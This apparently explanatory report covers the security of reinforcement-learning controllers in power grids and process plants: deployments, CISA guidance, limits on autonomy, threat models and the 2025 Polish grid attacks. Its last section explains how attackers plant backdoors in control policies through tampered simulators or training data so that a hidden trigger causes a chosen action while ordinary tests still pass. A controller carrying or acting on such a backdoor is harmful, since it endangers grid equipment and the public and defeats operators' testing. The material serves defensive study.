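# Securing Learned Controllers in Power Grids and Other Critical Infrastructure, from Design to Decommissioning

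## What a learned controller is and where it sits in an infrastructure system

A learned controller is a control program whose rule for turning measurements into actions comes from training rather than an engineer's specification. Its outputs can move valves in a chemical plant, operate switches in a substation or set a generator's power. Most controllers in power grids, waterworks and process plants still follow rules that people wrote and can read, but a small number of learned controllers now run alongside them.

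Protecting a learned controller is partly ordinary computer security, since an intruder who alters the program or its inputs can alter what the equipment does. Training adds another vulnerability, because anyone who can tamper with the training data or the simulator can influence the control rule that the controller learns, long before it operates real equipment. The controller also works alongside safety devices that protect people, and its security measures must not prevent those devices from acting.

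### The control loop

Every automatic controller repeats the same cycle. A sensor measures the process, the controller selects an action based on the reading, and an actuator, such as a valve, switch or motor, carries it out. The action changes the process, and the sensor measures the result in its next reading.

Take an illustrative case, simple enough to work out by hand. One point on a power line must keep its voltage between 0.95 and 1.05 of the nominal value, a band that Jin (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid*, gives as typical. The controller has one tool, a device that supplies reactive power. This is the part of alternating-current power that moves back and forth between equipment and the line without delivering net energy, and adding it raises the local voltage. Engineers count it in Mvar (megavolt-amperes reactive). In this example each additional Mvar raises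 the voltage by 0.02, and the policy, meaning the trained rule, orders a change in output of

(1.00 − measured voltage) / 0.02 Mvar.

If the sensor reads 0.96, the policy orders 2 Mvar more and the voltage rises to 1.00. If it reads 1.03, the policy orders 1.5 Mvar less and the voltage falls to 1.00. On a real line, the effect of one Mvar varies with load and with what neighbouring devices are doing. The formula does not include the limits 0.95 and 1.05, and nothing in it checks whether the measurement is correct.

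### How reinforcement learning produces a policy

An engineer could write that formula quickly. Reinforcement learning, the usual way of training a controller, works by trial and error and is worth using only where nobody can write such a formula.

In this method, the state is the information the controller has at a given moment (here, one voltage reading), the action is what it can do (a change in Mvar), and the reward is a number that scores the result. Suppose the designer sets the reward to the negative of the voltage's distance from 1.00. If the voltage starts at 0.96, an order of 1 Mvar raises it to 0.98 and scores −0.02. An order of 3 Mvar overshoots to 1.02 and also scores −0.02. An order of 2 Mvar scores 0, the best possible. After enough attempts from enough starting voltages, the training program arrives at orders that match the formula.

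Real problems stretch over time. A switching action that relieves one line now may overload another in an hour, so training aims at the expected value of a whole stream of rewards,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The resulting policy is usually a neural network, which is to say a large set of numerical weights. An engineer can run it on any input, but reading the weights won't reveal what it will do on the next one.

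People write the reward that a policy is trained to maximize, and the policy is only as sensible as that reward. In *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for grid control, the reward is a weighted sum of terms for keeping the grid running, keeping lines below capacity and keeping costs down. Changing the weights produces a different policy.

Hard limits fit awkwardly into this scheme. Jin describes the standard remedy, which assigns unsafe situations a separate cost and requires training to keep that cost under a threshold. In the common versions, the threshold applies to the expected cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still occasionally breach the limit. Jin acknowledges this and recommends such constraints for cases where occasional deviations are tolerable. That may be acceptable for a voltage that briefly drifts to 1.06, but not for an event that destroys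 a transformer.

Nearly all of this trial and error happens in a simulator, because early attempts are bad and making them on a live grid would be dangerous. The policy therefore learns the simulator's version of physics, including its mistakes. It may also learn a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that occurs only when a chosen signal appears in the measurements.

### From field devices to the business network

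Operational technology (OT) is the computers, networks and devices that monitor or move physical equipment. The widely used Purdue model sorts them into levels by distance from the physical process. The table adds the voltage example but otherwise follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies.

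| Level | What sits there | In the voltage example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors and actuators | The voltage sensor and the reactive-power device |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as programmable logic controllers and remote terminal units | The unit that turns an order in Mvar into a device setting |
| 2 | Supervisory systems for one process or line, including operators' screens | The control system that shows the voltage and may host the policy |
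| 3 | Site-wide systems, such as historians (databases of past measurements) | The voltage record, which may later become training data |
| 4–5 | Business and enterprise networks | The office computers where analysts study exported records |

A learned controller normally runs at level 1 or level 2. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, sells one that runs on edge controllers, which are small computers close to the equipment (Yokogawa, 2023). In other installations, the learned controller runs alongside a plant's main control system and sends its orders through that system. Either way, it depends on the systems around it to bring telemetry (the measurements that field devices send) up from level 0 and carry its orders back down.

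According to CISA, language models typically sit at levels 4 and 5, where they work on business processes and exported data, while predictive machine-learning models sit at levels 0 to 3. Most of CISA's examples at those lower levels detect faults or forecast maintenance. Direct control by a trained policy is rarer and more demanding.

The safety instrumented system is separate from normal control, with its own sensors, logic and actuators. It carries out safety functions, which are actions that bring a process to a safe state or keep it there, such as closing a fuel valve when pressure climbs too high. On a grid, protection relays do similar work when they trip an overloaded line. In the voltage example, a relay with its own sensor would disconnect the device if the voltage rose dangerously, whatever the policy had ordered. The separation is meant to keep the relay working even if a fault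 or an intrusion compromises the controller. Much of that protection is lost if both rely on the same sensor or network.

### Safety and security

Safety and security mean different things. CISA defines safety as physical safety, formally called functional safety, which concerns whether the process harms people or property. Security concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and of the systems that handle it. For a controller, this means protecting data, software and commands against deliberate interference.

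A plant can have security without safety, or the reverse. A controller with flawless passwords and encryption can still push a voltage to 1.10 per unit because it was trained badly. Another plant might have a controller with a poorly guarded network connection, but relays that would catch any dangerous command. Power engineers also use "security" to mean the grid's ability to keep running after it loses any single component. "Contingency tolerance" is a less confusing name for that ability.

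### Controllers that already run equipment

The longest public record of a learned controller running industrial equipment comes from a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators of one distillation tower used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automatic control had never worked for this task. ENEOS and Yokogawa built a simulator from plant data and trained a policy in it. Operators then spent six months reviewing the policy's recommendations and entering the ones they accepted by hand before the policy took direct control of the valves.

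In early 2022, the controller ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or a batch outside specification. Yokogawa reports that over the following year it handled swings of about 40°C in outdoor temperature and used 40% less steam than manual control. ENEOS formally adopted it in 2023, and by 2026 it had been running for more than four years. Fixed rules limit the commands it can issue. These rules are a simple form of runtime shield, a separate check that blocks or corrects an action before it reaches the equipment. The plant's alarms and interlocks, which stop equipment automatically when conditions turn dangerous, stayed active throughout.

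Four years of good performance in normal service is strong evidence that the controller is reliable, though the companies that built and bought the system kept the record, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. The record provides very little evidence of how the controller would perform if someone tried to mislead it.

A larger installation followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated policies control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas (Yokogawa, 2025). The engineers again trained the policies in a simulator. They introduced the system in three phases and connected it to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions stayed in place. Yokogawa's initial figures are a 10 to 15% cut in the use of steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and a cut of about 5% in electricity use, but a detailed evaluation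 was still under way when the company announced them.

Grid control rooms have moved more slowly, but at least one has handed a live task to an AI system. Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's transmission grid, buys "control energy" at short notice to keep generation and consumption balanced from moment to moment. Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, describes how the company's Optimizer began as an advisory tool that operators distrusted and hardly used. Between January and May 2025, Swissgrid turned it into an autopilot that picks and activates control energy by itself while operators regularly check the results. Steiner doesn't name the method behind it, so it may or may not be a learned controller in the strict sense, but it is certainly an AI system that acts on a national grid without a person approving each action.

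The evidence is thinner elsewhere. *Dubai's DEWA to deploy world's first AI virtual engineer for power network* (Saseendran, 2026) reports that the head of Dubai's electricity and water utility said an AI controller autonomously controls a gas turbine at the Jebel Ali power and desalination complex, but he gave no performance figures. This is about the closest any public case comes to the water sector, although the AI controls a turbine rather than a treatment process. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes systems that automatically adjust heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings and have begun to come online. The benefits it reports, more than double the energy reserves and costs about 10% lower, come from a model of one very cold week in Europe.

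### Tools that advise operators

The more common arrangement in grid control rooms leaves the decision with a person. TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, has a tool called GridOptions that proposes ways of rearranging connections inside substations to relieve crowded lines. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes a first version that covers nine substations. It has about an hour the evening before to narrow an enormous number of possibilities to some 20 or 30 plans for the next day, and the operator picks one. The tool searches with power-flow calculations and optimisation, not a trained policy. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) found that tools of this kind still only gave context and recommendations.

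NESO, the system operator for Great Britain, counted 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States with partly developed and operational tools for this kind of switching. Most still need a support team to run the simulations and brief the operators. NESO estimated that full automation would cost £50–100 million over several years.

Trained policies may enter control rooms as a source of recommendations for human dispatchers. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) tests such a set-up in simulation. A dispatcher watches the grid in five-minute steps and receives a recommended action from a reinforcement-learning policy, along with the action's predicted effect and a confidence level. The dispatcher can accept the recommendation, ask for more information or look for an alternative. According to AI4REALNET (2026), the project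 behind that work, humans remain accountable for such decisions.

### What simulation studies show, and what still stands in the way

Most research on learned grid control has been done only in simulation. One early example, Grid Mind, addresses a problem close to the voltage problem above. In *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained it on simulated data and tested it in tens of thousands of scenarios. The results looked promising, but they came from a standard test grid with 14 buses (connection points), whereas a real transmission grid has hundreds or thousands.

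RL2Grid, written partly by staff of the French, British and German grid operators RTE, National Grid ESO and 50Hertz, shows how much that difference matters. The task is to keep a simulated grid running for a month in five-minute steps. The survival rate is the fraction of the month that the grid lasts before demand goes unmet or part of the network splits off. The number of possible actions grows rapidly with size. A substation joining a total of seven lines, generators and loads has 55 possible rearrangements, while one in the larger test grids can have more than 65,000.

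On the grid with 14 substations, a popular training algorithm called PPO reached a survival rate of 0.74. It reached 0.99 once the researchers added a rule of thumb from human operators, to do nothing while every line is below 95% of its capacity. On grids with 36 and 118 substations, no algorithm got past 0.29, or about nine days out of the month, even with only 50 switching actions to choose from and help from operators' rules.

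On the small grid, the version of PPO trained with explicit safety constraints controlled the grid poorly and overloaded lines more severely than the unconstrained versions did. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made the problem harder to learn. If so, writing safety into the training objective does not replace checks outside the policy.

These scores are closer to a floor than a ceiling. The researchers used standard algorithms, capped data collection at 48 hours, and did not run the specialised programs that people have entered in grid-control competitions. Still, they list obstacles that a better algorithm alone won't remove:

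- The simulated grids are too small, and their data are realistic but synthetic.
- Random line failures stand in for contingency tolerance, where an operator has to cover the loss of every single component.
- The simulator permits switching that real substations can't perform, and it handles overloads differently from real operators, who try to prevent overheating at all costs.

Jin adds that learned controllers are hard to fit into systems that were not designed for them. These difficulties partly explain why process plants adopted learned controllers before power grids did. ENEOS handed over two valves on one tower, with a clear objective and a manual routine to fall back on, whereas a grid operator would be handing over thousands of interacting switches.

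Another worry, which tests of a single controller can't address, is that one operator's use of AI may cause problems for others. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a grid with several operators, giving AI to more and more of them. Overall performance began to decline because the operators without AI struggled to respond to unexpected moves by those with it.

### The stages of a controller's life

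A controller's life begins with design, when its owner decides what it may control and what it will connect to. Development covers the data, the simulator and the training. Testing and approval come next, then operation, which may last for years. Change should be a separate stage, because retraining, new software or rebuilt equipment can each invalidate the test results. Retirement is the last stage. CISA's guidance uses four stages (design, procurement or development, deployment, and operation and maintenance) and has no separate stage for retirement.

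The ENEOS controller has been through most of these. Engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, and the same model was used afterwards, which Yokogawa presents as evidence of robustness. That may well be right, but a change in the plant is also a reason to check that the old approval still holds. The controller has not yet been retired. Operators can switch it off at any time and return to conventional operation, which on that tower used to mean a person adjusting two valves every 15 minutes.

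## Deciding what the controller may do and what it may connect to

Before anyone trains a controller, its owner has to decide whether the job needs learning, how much the controller may do without a person's approval, which way data flows between it and other networks, and who can change it or switch it off. An intruder who corrupts the controller years later can do whatever those decisions allow the controller to do. If it can only show suggestions on a screen, the intruder can give operators bad suggestions but can't use it to open circuit breakers.

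The guidance that CISA and its partners published on 3 December 2025 covers all of these decisions. The partners are the Australian Signals Directorate, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and FBI, and the cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Under the guidance's four principles, owners should understand the risks particular to AI, consider whether AI belongs in a given OT setting, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms. The guidance is voluntary, so it binds a supplier only where an owner writes its terms into a contract.

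### Whether the job needs learning

CISA advises owners to check whether an established technology already meets their need before pursuing a more complex AI system. In announcing the guidance, NSA (2025) advises integrating AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. The comparison should include the extra hardware and software that will need protection, and whether the owner has the staff to maintain it. Defining success in advance also helps. In CISA's fictional example, a company considering AI to predict generator failures wants 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and limits the system's data collection to 80% of the network's bandwidth.

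The one-device voltage controller fails this test because its rule fits on one line. Training a neural network to reproduce that line would gain nothing and would add a dataset, a simulator and a file of weights, all of which someone could tamper with. The formula is also easier to protect, since anyone who can read it can check that nobody has altered it. The distillation tower at Yokkaichi passes the test because conventional automatic control had never worked there.

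Suppose now that the line has several interacting devices and a shifting load, and that the owner has good reason to use learning. *Learning new attack vectors from misuse cases with deep reinforcement learning* (2023) defines a controller of this kind. Its state is the set of voltages at the grid's connection points, and its actions are the amounts of reactive power at the points it controls. The paper adds that a real controller may observe only some of the voltages. This matters for security as well as performance, because a policy can't react to harm at a point it doesn't measure.

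### How much authority to give it

In the most cautious arrangement, the policy recommends an order and a person decides whether to enter it. An attacker who corrupts the policy must then also get a bad order past the operator. How hard that is depends on what the operator can check. Suppose the true voltage is 1.00, but an intruder has altered the reading to 0.96. The policy recommends 2 Mvar more, which would be right if the voltage were 0.96. The operator's screen also shows 0.96, so the operator approves the order and the real voltage rises to 1.04. A person is more likely to catch a bad policy than a bad measurement. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against alternative sensors, including their own senses, and in this example only a check of that kind would help.

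With bounded set-points, the policy acts by itself but only within fixed limits. (A set-point is a target value that a lower-level device then holds.) The effect of a limit is easy to calculate here. If the line would sit at voltage V without the device, and the policy may order at most Q Mvar in either direction, its worst possible order moves the voltage to

V − 0.02Q or V + 0.02Q.

With V at 1.00 and Q at 2, the voltage stays between 0.96 and 1.04 whatever the policy does. On an evening of heavy load, V might be 0.96, and then the worst order takes the voltage to 0.92, well outside the permitted band. To make every order safe for any V between 0.96 and 1.04, the owner would have to cut Q to 0.5 Mvar. But then the device could raise a low voltage only from 0.96 to 0.97, which hardly justifies installing it. Any fixed limit that leaves the controller enough range to be useful also lets it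 push the voltage outside the band.

A limit that changes with conditions works better than a fixed one. For instance, it could forbid any order that lowers an already low voltage, though it would need a voltage measurement that the attacker hasn't also altered. Limiting how fast the policy may change the device's output also helps, because it leaves time for an alarm and a human response. If the policy may change the output by only 0.5 Mvar a minute, it shifts the voltage by at most 0.01 a minute and needs at least five minutes to lower it from 1.00 to 0.95.

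Direct switching gives the policy the most authority, since it lets the policy open and close breakers. A limit can reduce a 3 Mvar request to 2, but it can't reduce a switching order, because a breaker is either open or closed. The owner can restrict the policy to a list of permitted actions, but the same action may be harmless at night when demand is low and cause an overload the next afternoon. The list therefore needs conditions, and somebody has to check them against the state of the whole network.

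Limits on individual devices can also be inadequate when one company controls many of them. Many owners of grid batteries, for example, let an outside firm, called an optimiser, trade their battery's output across power markets, so the login used for trading also controls the battery's output. Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller* (2026) reports an estimate by Rafael Narezzi, head of the London firm Centrii, that 400 battery units acting together could black out Great Britain. That is about 29% of the British fleet, or roughly 1.9 GW. The grid there can suddenly lose 1.32 GW and stay within its statutory frequency limits, and Narezzi puts the outer ceiling at 1.8 GW. Well beyond that, the frequency could fall to 48.8 Hz, the level at which relays automatically disconnect whole blocks of customers.

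An attacker wouldn't need to break into 400 sites, because far fewer optimisers and manufacturers' cloud platforms control them, and several of these dispatch hundreds of megawatts each.

The unit counts deserve little weight. They come from one company's model, and the same document's estimate for a regional grid is about a hundred times smaller than its figure for Texas, with no attempt to reconcile the two. As Help Net Security points out, no such attack has happened. But the point about pooled control doesn't depend on the counts, and it applies equally to a learned policy that a vendor runs at hundreds of sites, where each site's owner sees only a small and apparently harmless device. Someone has to cap the total power that a single account can change at once.

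### Human approval when the process is faster than people

CISA tells owners to limit how much AI actively controls OT without a person taking part in the decisions. It cites safety and delay, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments.

The advice is practical for much of this infrastructure. TenneT's operators choose their switching plans the evening before, and even the five-minute steps in simulated grid dispatch leave time to read and consider a recommendation.

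Frequency control doesn't leave time for human approval. After an unusually large loss of power in Britain, the grid has to hold its frequency near 49.2 Hz for up to 60 seconds, and batteries are paid to respond to such events. A battery that waited for a dispatcher to review and approve a recommendation would probably be too late to help. Requiring human approval for every action would therefore exclude learned controllers from this work. That may be right in some cases, but not because automation is new there, since relays have long disconnected customers without human approval. Learned controllers differ from relays in that an engineer can't simply read the rule they follow.

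CISA's wording allows a middle course, since it says "limit" rather than "forbid". Where AI actively updates control logic, CISA suggests using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the system's state to trigger human intervention. The person then approves the limits beforehand and watches the results instead of approving each order, much as Swissgrid's operators do with their autopilot. This is reasonable, but it is a weaker safeguard than "human in the loop" suggests, because in a fast event only the limits protect the system, and the person finds out afterwards how well they worked. A learned controller is a poor choice for a task that happens too fast for a person to approve each order if the task is also too dangerous to rely on a fixed limit.

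Operator approval also becomes a weaker safeguard over time, because an operator who has accepted many good recommendations is unlikely to examine the next one closely. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills that staff need when the system fails.

### Which way the data flows

CISA prefers what it calls push-based architectures. The OT network sends selected data out to the AI system, and the AI system has no standing connection back in. Where data must reach a business network, CISA recommends one-way transfer and audited staging buffers, which are holding areas where staff can inspect what passes through. Someone who breaks into an AI system on the office network then obtains copies of voltage readings but no route to the device that sets the voltage. (The copies have some value to an attacker as a guide to where the grid is weak.)

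This works well for an advisory tool, because a person carries the recommendation back. A controller that acts has to send commands to equipment, so its traffic can't all be outbound. The owner can still keep the route short if the policy runs inside the OT network on a small computer near the device, as Yokogawa's does, and operating data flows out for training. Then only new versions of the policy have to come in, which should happen rarely and after inspection. A policy hosted in a vendor's cloud is much less suitable because it needs a permanent inbound connection, and CISA warns that cloud hosting can delay data and add security risks.

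Many grid networks fall well short of this design. According to The Hacker News' *Survey of 100+ Energy Systems Reveals Critical OT Cybersecurity Gaps* (2026), the company OMICRON examined more than 100 substations, power plants and control centres and found insecure outside connections and weak segmentation, meaning that networks were poorly divided into parts with guarded crossings between them. It often found problems within half an hour of connecting its monitoring equipment. OMICRON sells that equipment and drew the data from its own installations, so the survey can't be taken as representative of the industry. The findings still suggest that owners should inspect the network as built, because its diagram may show separations that no longer exist.

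### Who can change it or switch it off

Every operator on shift should be able to switch a learned controller off. An intruder who misuses the off switch forces the plant back to its fallback controller, which is tolerable as long as the fallback works. CISA wants every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Very few people should be able to install a new policy or widen the controller's limits, because an intruder who can install a policy can choose how the plant behaves.

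Vendors complicate this, because they often hold both powers. CISA notes that some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to function. An owner could acquire a learned component and an outside connection in the course of replacing old equipment, without ever having decided to use AI. CISA therefore wants owners to demand the following from suppliers:

- contracts that state explicitly which AI features a product has and what they do;
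- a software bill of materials, which is a list of the components inside a product, along with information on where its AI models are hosted;
- notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action;
- a clear policy on what the vendor may do with operating data;
- an answer on whether the product can run on site, without continuous access to the vendor's cloud;
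- stated conditions for turning AI features on or off, with the operator in control.

The last two matter most for limiting harm, since they determine whether the vendor needs permanent access and who has the final say. A vendor whose business depends on a cloud service also has the most reason to resist them. A national grid operator can probably insist on them anyway, but a small water utility buying standard pumps may have to take what is in the catalogue.

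CISA also recommends that logs record the AI under its own identity, separate from those of people and ordinary machines. Otherwise, an investigator may not be able to tell whether an operator, the policy or an intruder sent a given command.

### A threat model for the voltage controller

A threat model sets out where an attacker could get into a system, what each route requires and what damage could follow. The Oldenburg researchers use a template that records each unwanted scenario step by step, with the people behind it, its likelihood and its worst outcome. For conventional grid control, *Application of Correlation Indices on Intrusion Detection Systems* (2018) lists the field devices, the control centre and the network links between them as entry points. A learned controller has all of these, plus the training data, the simulator and the file that holds the trained weights.

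The table assumes that the voltage policy may order up to 2 Mvar in either direction and that the level 1 unit, which passes orders to the device, enforces this limit.

| Point of entry | What an attacker needs | What the controller's authority then permits |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The ability to alter stored measurements before training | A badly trained policy, possibly with a backdoor, whose orders stay within 2 Mvar |
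| Simulator | Access to the developers' computers or to a supplier of the simulation software | A policy that learned false physics, also held to 2 Mvar |
| Model file | Access to the place where the owner stores the policy, or to the route by which updates arrive | Any behaviour the attacker chooses, within 2 Mvar |
| Measurements | Control of the sensor or of its link to the policy | Wrong orders from a sound policy, within 2 Mvar |
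| Command channel | A position on the network from which the equipment accepts orders | Up to 2 Mvar if the attacker's orders pass through the level 1 unit, or the device's full range if they bypass it |
| Vendor access | A vendor's account, or an employee who has one | Whatever that account can reach, perhaps including the limit itself and the same controller at other sites |

If the policy only gave advice, an attacker who tampered with the data, simulator, model file or measurements would also need an operator to approve the resulting order. An attacker on the command channel would not need that approval, because forged orders bypass the policy. If the policy could switch breakers, any of these attacks could disconnect a line.

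The table also depends on where the limit is enforced. If the same program contains both the policy and the 2 Mvar limit, an attacker who replaces the program removes both. If the limit is in the level 1 unit, the attacker has to break into a second device. A properly separate protection relay is another obstacle.

An attacker can tamper with a policy's training without entering the OT network, because the owner installs the compromised policy. The tampering can keep affecting the controller after the attacker has lost access, and if a vendor supplies the same policy to many customers, it reaches all of them. An attacker who is already inside the OT network and can send commands to the equipment seems to have little reason to spend months corrupting a dataset in the hope that the policy learns the intended flaw, since they can do damage directly.

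### Intruders who have reached grid equipment

The routes through measurements and commands are a real risk. On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident response teams, describes the aim as purely destructive and compares the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026). In July 2026 the UK and the EU formally blamed Centre 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* (2026).

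The attackers got in through internet-facing firewalls that let users log in without a second proof of identity. Help Net Security's *Poland's energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026) quotes CERT Polska's finding that the attackers then compromised remote terminal units, protection relays and operators' screens at the substations that connect the farms to the grid. The US government alert *Poland energy sector cyber incident highlights OT and ICS security gaps* adds that they used default passwords to reach the screens and terminal units. Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* explains that the distribution company monitors and controls the farms through these substations, which usually have no staff on site.

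Electricity and heat kept flowing throughout the attack. But the attackers cut communications and remote control at multiple sites, damaged firmware, wiped controllers and disabled protection relays, according to Digital Watch's *CERT Polska reports coordinated cyber sabotage targeting Poland's energy infrastructure*. A learned voltage controller at one of those substations could have lost its measurements and its command path on the same day. The disabled relays are more worrying, because every argument for giving a learned controller some authority depends on an independent device catching its worst mistakes.

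CERT Polska (2026) announced in August 2026 that an investigation of more than three months had uncovered an attack on a second heat and power plant, also in December 2025, by a route it had not seen before. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* covers activity at a wind farm, movement through a private APN and disruptive actions at the plant. A private APN is a closed section of a mobile phone network that a company reserves for its own equipment. An intruder who controls one device on it may be able to reach others, yet owners tend to treat such a link as safe because outsiders can't see it. Zero trust addresses this weakness by authorising each request explicitly, regardless of where on the network it comes from.

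### Insiders and trusted access

Some attackers already have access to the systems they attack. In North America, the mandatory NERC CIP standards govern who may reach important grid systems. *Risk Overview*, published by MRO, one of the regional bodies that oversee grid reliability there, says these standards do little against a malicious employee. Rules that restrict access by role offer limited control over someone whose role includes that access. An administrator with broad rights may be able to move between several systems that the standards are meant to keep separate.

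In *The emerging landscape of cyberthreats in SCADA deployment* (2026), Ten, Dilworth and colleagues tried to quantify the difference between insiders and outsiders. The publisher's summary, KeAi Publishing's *How insider threats reshape cybersecurity risks in power grids*, describes a model in which an attack moves a transmission system from one state to another with some probability. The researchers estimate the long-run probability of each state and weight it by the consequences.

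Insiders can reach the serious states in fewer steps, and each step is more likely to succeed. In a hypothetical case, an outsider who needs four steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds about 6% of the time, while an insider who needs two steps, each with an 80% chance, succeeds 64% of the time. Defenders also have fewer steps to notice when the attacker is an insider, so a log with no signs of an attack is not good evidence that the risk is low.

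The researchers then simulated several defences. Zero-trust segmentation cut modelled exposure to cyber compromise by 68.55%. Privileged access workstations (locked-down computers reserved for administrative work) cut modelled exposure from links between the cyber and physical systems by 45.58%. No single measure substantially reduced every major risk, and the best choice depended on the assumed mix of outsiders, insiders and compromised suppliers.

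Segmentation still got the best overall score when the researchers weighted the risks evenly, but it improved on the baseline by only 7.6%. That figure is probably more useful than the 68.55% to an owner deciding what to buy. Both figures come from a simulation and depend on its probabilities, which KeAi Publishing's summary doesn't give, and a simulation of this kind can't support two decimal places.

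The general result is easier to believe than the percentages, and it applies to the voltage controller. Segmentation would put a barrier between the office network and the policy, but it would protect much less against a vendor's engineer whose account exists to install new policies. To reduce that risk, the owner could require a second person to approve each new model file, and could keep the 2 Mvar limit in a unit that the vendor's account can't change.

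## Backdoors planted through the simulator or training data

Anyone who relies on a learned policy is also trusting whoever built the simulator, because training keeps whatever behaviour earns reward in simulation, even if the simulation misrepresents the real system. Yet engineers tend to treat the simulator as a tool and check it only for accuracy.

Suppose an attacker changes one number in the voltage controller's simulator, without touching the reward, the training program or the finished policy. Each Mvar now raises the simulated voltage by 0.01 instead of 0.02, so training produces a policy that orders twice as much reactive power as it should. If nothing limits its orders, the policy responds to a reading of 0.96 on the real line by ordering 4 Mvar, which raises the voltage to 1.04. The next order brings it back to 0.96, and the swings continue until somebody switches the controller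 off.

Tampered data can do the same damage when engineers build the simulator from plant records, as they did for the distillation tower at Yokkaichi. The first trial on the real line would expose this crude attack, but a backdoor is much harder to find.

### The attacker's two aims

The attacker wants the policy to take a chosen action whenever the trigger appears, and to perform as well as a clean policy whenever it doesn't. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) quantify both aims in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*. Attack success depends on how close the policy's action comes to the attacker's target, averaged over triggered states. Stealth depends on the difference in expected total reward between the backdoored policy and a clean one on the normal task, and the attacker wants that difference to be zero.

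An ordinary performance test measures how well the policy does the normal job, so an attacker who achieves the second aim has already made sure that the policy passes. More tests of the same kind won't help. Rathbun and colleagues require triggered states to lie outside the set of states that normal operation produces, which means a tester could replay ten years of recorded voltages without ever showing the policy the trigger. (Testing also has statistical limits when failures are merely rare, but here the failure is absent from the test altogether.)

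### How much access the attacker needs

Early research assumed a powerful attacker. In TrojDRL, a 2019 attack, the attacker poisons a small part of the training data and also alters the rewards. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning. In *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021), the attacker controls the whole training process. The attacker is a malicious developer who is hired by a customer to train a policy, or whose finished policy the customer downloads. The customer can spot suspicious program structure but can't find behaviour hidden in a neural network's weights.

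Wang and colleagues tested a backdoor on simulated wrestlers and runners. An inconspicuous action by the opponent triggered it and cut the victim's winning rate by 17% to 37%. The attacker did not need to alter the policy's inputs directly after delivering it. *Stop-and-Go* (2020) had already examined a backdoor in an infrastructure setting, a learned system for controlling traffic congestion. According to Wang and colleagues, a car could activate that backdoor by speeding up or slowing down.

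*PNAct* (2025) assumes a similar malicious supplier and extends backdoors to safe reinforcement learning, which accounts for safety constraints during training. An owner therefore can't rely on those constraints to protect against a backdoor.

Grid researchers haven't always taken this threat seriously. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) assumes that a learned model is hard to compromise, partly because operators often keep a secure copy of the control algorithm, so it studies false measurements instead. But a secure copy offers little protection if the policy was already corrupt when the operator received it.

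Later attacks needed less access to the victim's training. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), Yu and colleagues describe an attacker who supplies other agents for the victim to train with. These agents plant the backdoor through legitimate actions, without altering inputs or rewards. Rathbun and colleagues go further and assume that the attacker only develops and releases the simulator. Many simulators receive an action and return the next state, while the customer's own program calculates the reward. The attacker in this study can't see or change the rewards and doesn't know the customer's task.

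### Why training selects the attacker's action

The attack, which Rathbun and colleagues call Daze, occasionally makes the simulator carry out a different action from the one the policy chose. It does not change the simulated physics.

When the voltage is at 1.00, the voltage controller's best order is to change nothing, and the reward is 0. If the trigger appears and the policy gives the order that the attacker wants, the simulator doesn't carry it out, and training continues as though the trigger had never appeared, so the reward stays at 0. If the policy responds to the trigger with any other order, the simulator carries out random orders for the next few steps. A random order between −2 and +2 Mvar moves the voltage by 0.02 on average, so the first step alone lowers the expected reward by 0.02, and the voltage error tends to grow as more random orders follow. Over many repetitions, training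 favours the attacker's order because it is the only one that doesn't lower the expected reward.

The owner's reward program correctly gives bad voltages bad scores throughout, yet the policy learns from these scores to do what the attacker wants. The simulator does not carry out the attacker's command when the trigger is present, so the command does no harm there, but the equipment on the real line will carry it out.

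Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about any policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator, meaning that no other policy earns more reward there. Such a policy achieves both of the attacker's aims, because it takes the attacker's action in every triggered state and is also optimal in the untampered simulator in every normal state.

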